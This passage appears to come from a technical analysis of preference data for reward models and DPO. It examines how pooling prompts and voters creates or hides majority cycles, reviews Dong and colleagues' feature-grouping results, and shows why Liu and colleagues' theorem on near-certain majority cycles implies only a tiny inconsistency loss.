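Each win rate in the Arena analysis pools many prompts and many voters. Suppose the models' answers rank A, B, C from best to worst on a third of prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. If voters always choose the better answer, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of votes, so the pooled votes form a cycle. But a DPO policy could still fit every vote, because it scores the responses to each prompt separately and the order is consistent within each prompt.

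Cycle sums can differ from zero even if no two models rank in opposite orders on different prompts. Suppose that on half the prompts, B's and C's answers have equal rewards and A's is 3 higher. On the other half, A's and B's answers have equal rewards, 3 higher than C's. If every vote follows Bradley-Terry, A beats B 72.6% of the time overall, and B beats C equally often. A single score for each model would predict from these rates that A beats C 87.6% of the time, but A actually wins 95.3% of the time.

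Pooling can also hide cycles. If preferences form a cycle in one direction on half the prompts and in the opposite direction on the other half, the pooled win rates can all be 50%. The Arena result therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on DPO's inconsistency loss on individual prompts.

Pooling voters, unlike pooling prompts, can affect DPO directly. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each additional step of true difference raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. If people with different sensitivities judge different pairs of responses to one prompt, the log odds may not sum to zero around a loop, even if everyone agrees on which response is better.

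### Jokes, sushi and dialogue responses

Dong and colleagues studied data in which many people judge the same items. The Jester dataset contains individual ratings of jokes, Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of responses in multi-turn dialogues. The researchers converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise win probabilities. Each person's ratings or rankings are consistent, so any cyclic part in Jester or Sushi must come from pooling different people's preferences.

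The researchers represented each item's text with features from a pretrained model and gave items with matching features the same score. With more features, the reward could distinguish more items. They split the loss above the noise floor into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different items as the same, and the agreement cost comes from scores that don't match the win probabilities between the resulting groups.

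As the number of features increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets, both for a fitted reward and for DPO's implicit reward. Dong and colleagues present these results only as curves, which show the direction of the change but give no figure to compare with Xing's 0.0009 nats.

A more detailed representation can raise the agreement cost without making the reward less accurate. On the 2/3 cycle with independent draws, for example, the best reward is 0.038 nats above the noise floor whether or not the features distinguish A from C. This whole gap is agreement cost if they do and embedding loss if they don't.

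Adding features that only split existing groups can't increase the total loss of the best reward, because each new group can keep the score of the group it came from. But Dong and colleagues report that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. In their synthetic data, extra features only split groups, so cyclic preferences alone can't explain any increase in loss there. One possible cause is that gradient descent stopped before it reached the minimum, which may take longer when there are more scores to fit.

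The DPO results have a further problem, because the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group instead of refitting them to each grouping. Splitting a group can then increase the loss even when there is no cycle. For example, suppose A beats B 73% of the time, but the policy's implicit reward is 1 lower for A than for B. If the features can't distinguish the two responses, both get the same average reward, and the loss on that pair is 0.111 nats above the noise floor. Once the features distinguish them, the excess rises to 0.462 nats, although two responses can't form a majority cycle. When the features distinguish every response, the agreement cost of a fixed policy is therefore only an upper limit on the inconsistency loss.

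### Why majority cycles can be almost certain but nearly harmless

The small loss in the Arena votes may seem to conflict with the theorem of Liu and colleagues, under which majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses, n, grows. The theorem assumes that at least three annotators each draw a strict ranking of the responses independently from the same distribution. In one version, all rankings are equally likely. In the other, the distribution is a Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight λ and fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. These weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows. In both versions, the probability that the majorities contain no cycle is at most c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants independent of n.

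These assumptions allow a scalar reward to fit the whole population perfectly. In a Luce ranking, response i comes before response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log λ. The population therefore has no inconsistency loss. The cycles in the theorem come from the limited number of annotators, just as a few coin flips between equally good responses can form a cycle. The limits on the weights keep the rewards in a fixed range, so as the number of responses grows, more of them have nearly equal rewards, and the majority vote between two such responses is close to a coin flip.

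If three annotators rank the responses and all rankings are equally likely, any three given responses have a 5.6% chance of forming a majority cycle. They form one only if the annotators' rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB in some order, or the three reverse rankings, which accounts for 12 of the 216 possible combinations. A set of 100 responses contains 33 separate groups of three, and the orders within these groups are independent, so the probability that the whole set has no cycle is at most (17/18)³³, or 15%. With 300 responses, it is at most 0.3%.

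A cycle becomes more likely because there are more triples to search, and not because preferences within each triple become more cyclic. To see how little the cycles add to the loss, consider a larger panel of m annotators with equally likely rankings. Around any three responses, each annotator's win margins sum to 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the panel's average has a variance of 1/m. Near even odds, log odds are about twice the win margin, so the cycle sum has a variance of about 4/m. If all pairs count equally, the mean squared cyclic part is (n − 2)/(3n) times the mean squared cycle sum. The one-eighth estimate then gives an average inconsistency loss of about

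(n − 2)/(6nm),

which is always less than 1/(6m). The table shows the results for 101 annotators.

| Responses | Triples | Expected number of cyclic triples | Approximate inconsistency loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 120 | 10 | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 4,060 | 350 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 14,000 | 0.0016 |

With 100 responses, about 14,000 triples form majority cycles, but the best scalar reward's inconsistency loss is only about 0.25% of a coin flip's loss. Xing's noise correction subtracts the kind of cyclic part that a limited number of votes produces even when a scalar reward fits the underlying preferences. The theorem is therefore compatible with the small loss that remains in the Arena votes.

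The theorem implies little about small sets of responses. With the four responses per prompt in UltraFeedback, for example, three annotators with random rankings would produce a majority cycle at most 22% of the time. Real populations may contain cycles that don't disappear as the panel grows, as in Condorcet's example with three equal groups. Liu and colleagues estimate that if the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses are chosen at random, about 6% of populations have a majority cycle.

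In the random panel, the noise that a scalar reward can fit affects DPO more than the cycles do. With 101 annotators and 100 equally good responses, the best-fitting reward gap between two responses is typically about 0.16, although the true gap is zero. At β = 0.1, this gap changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 5.
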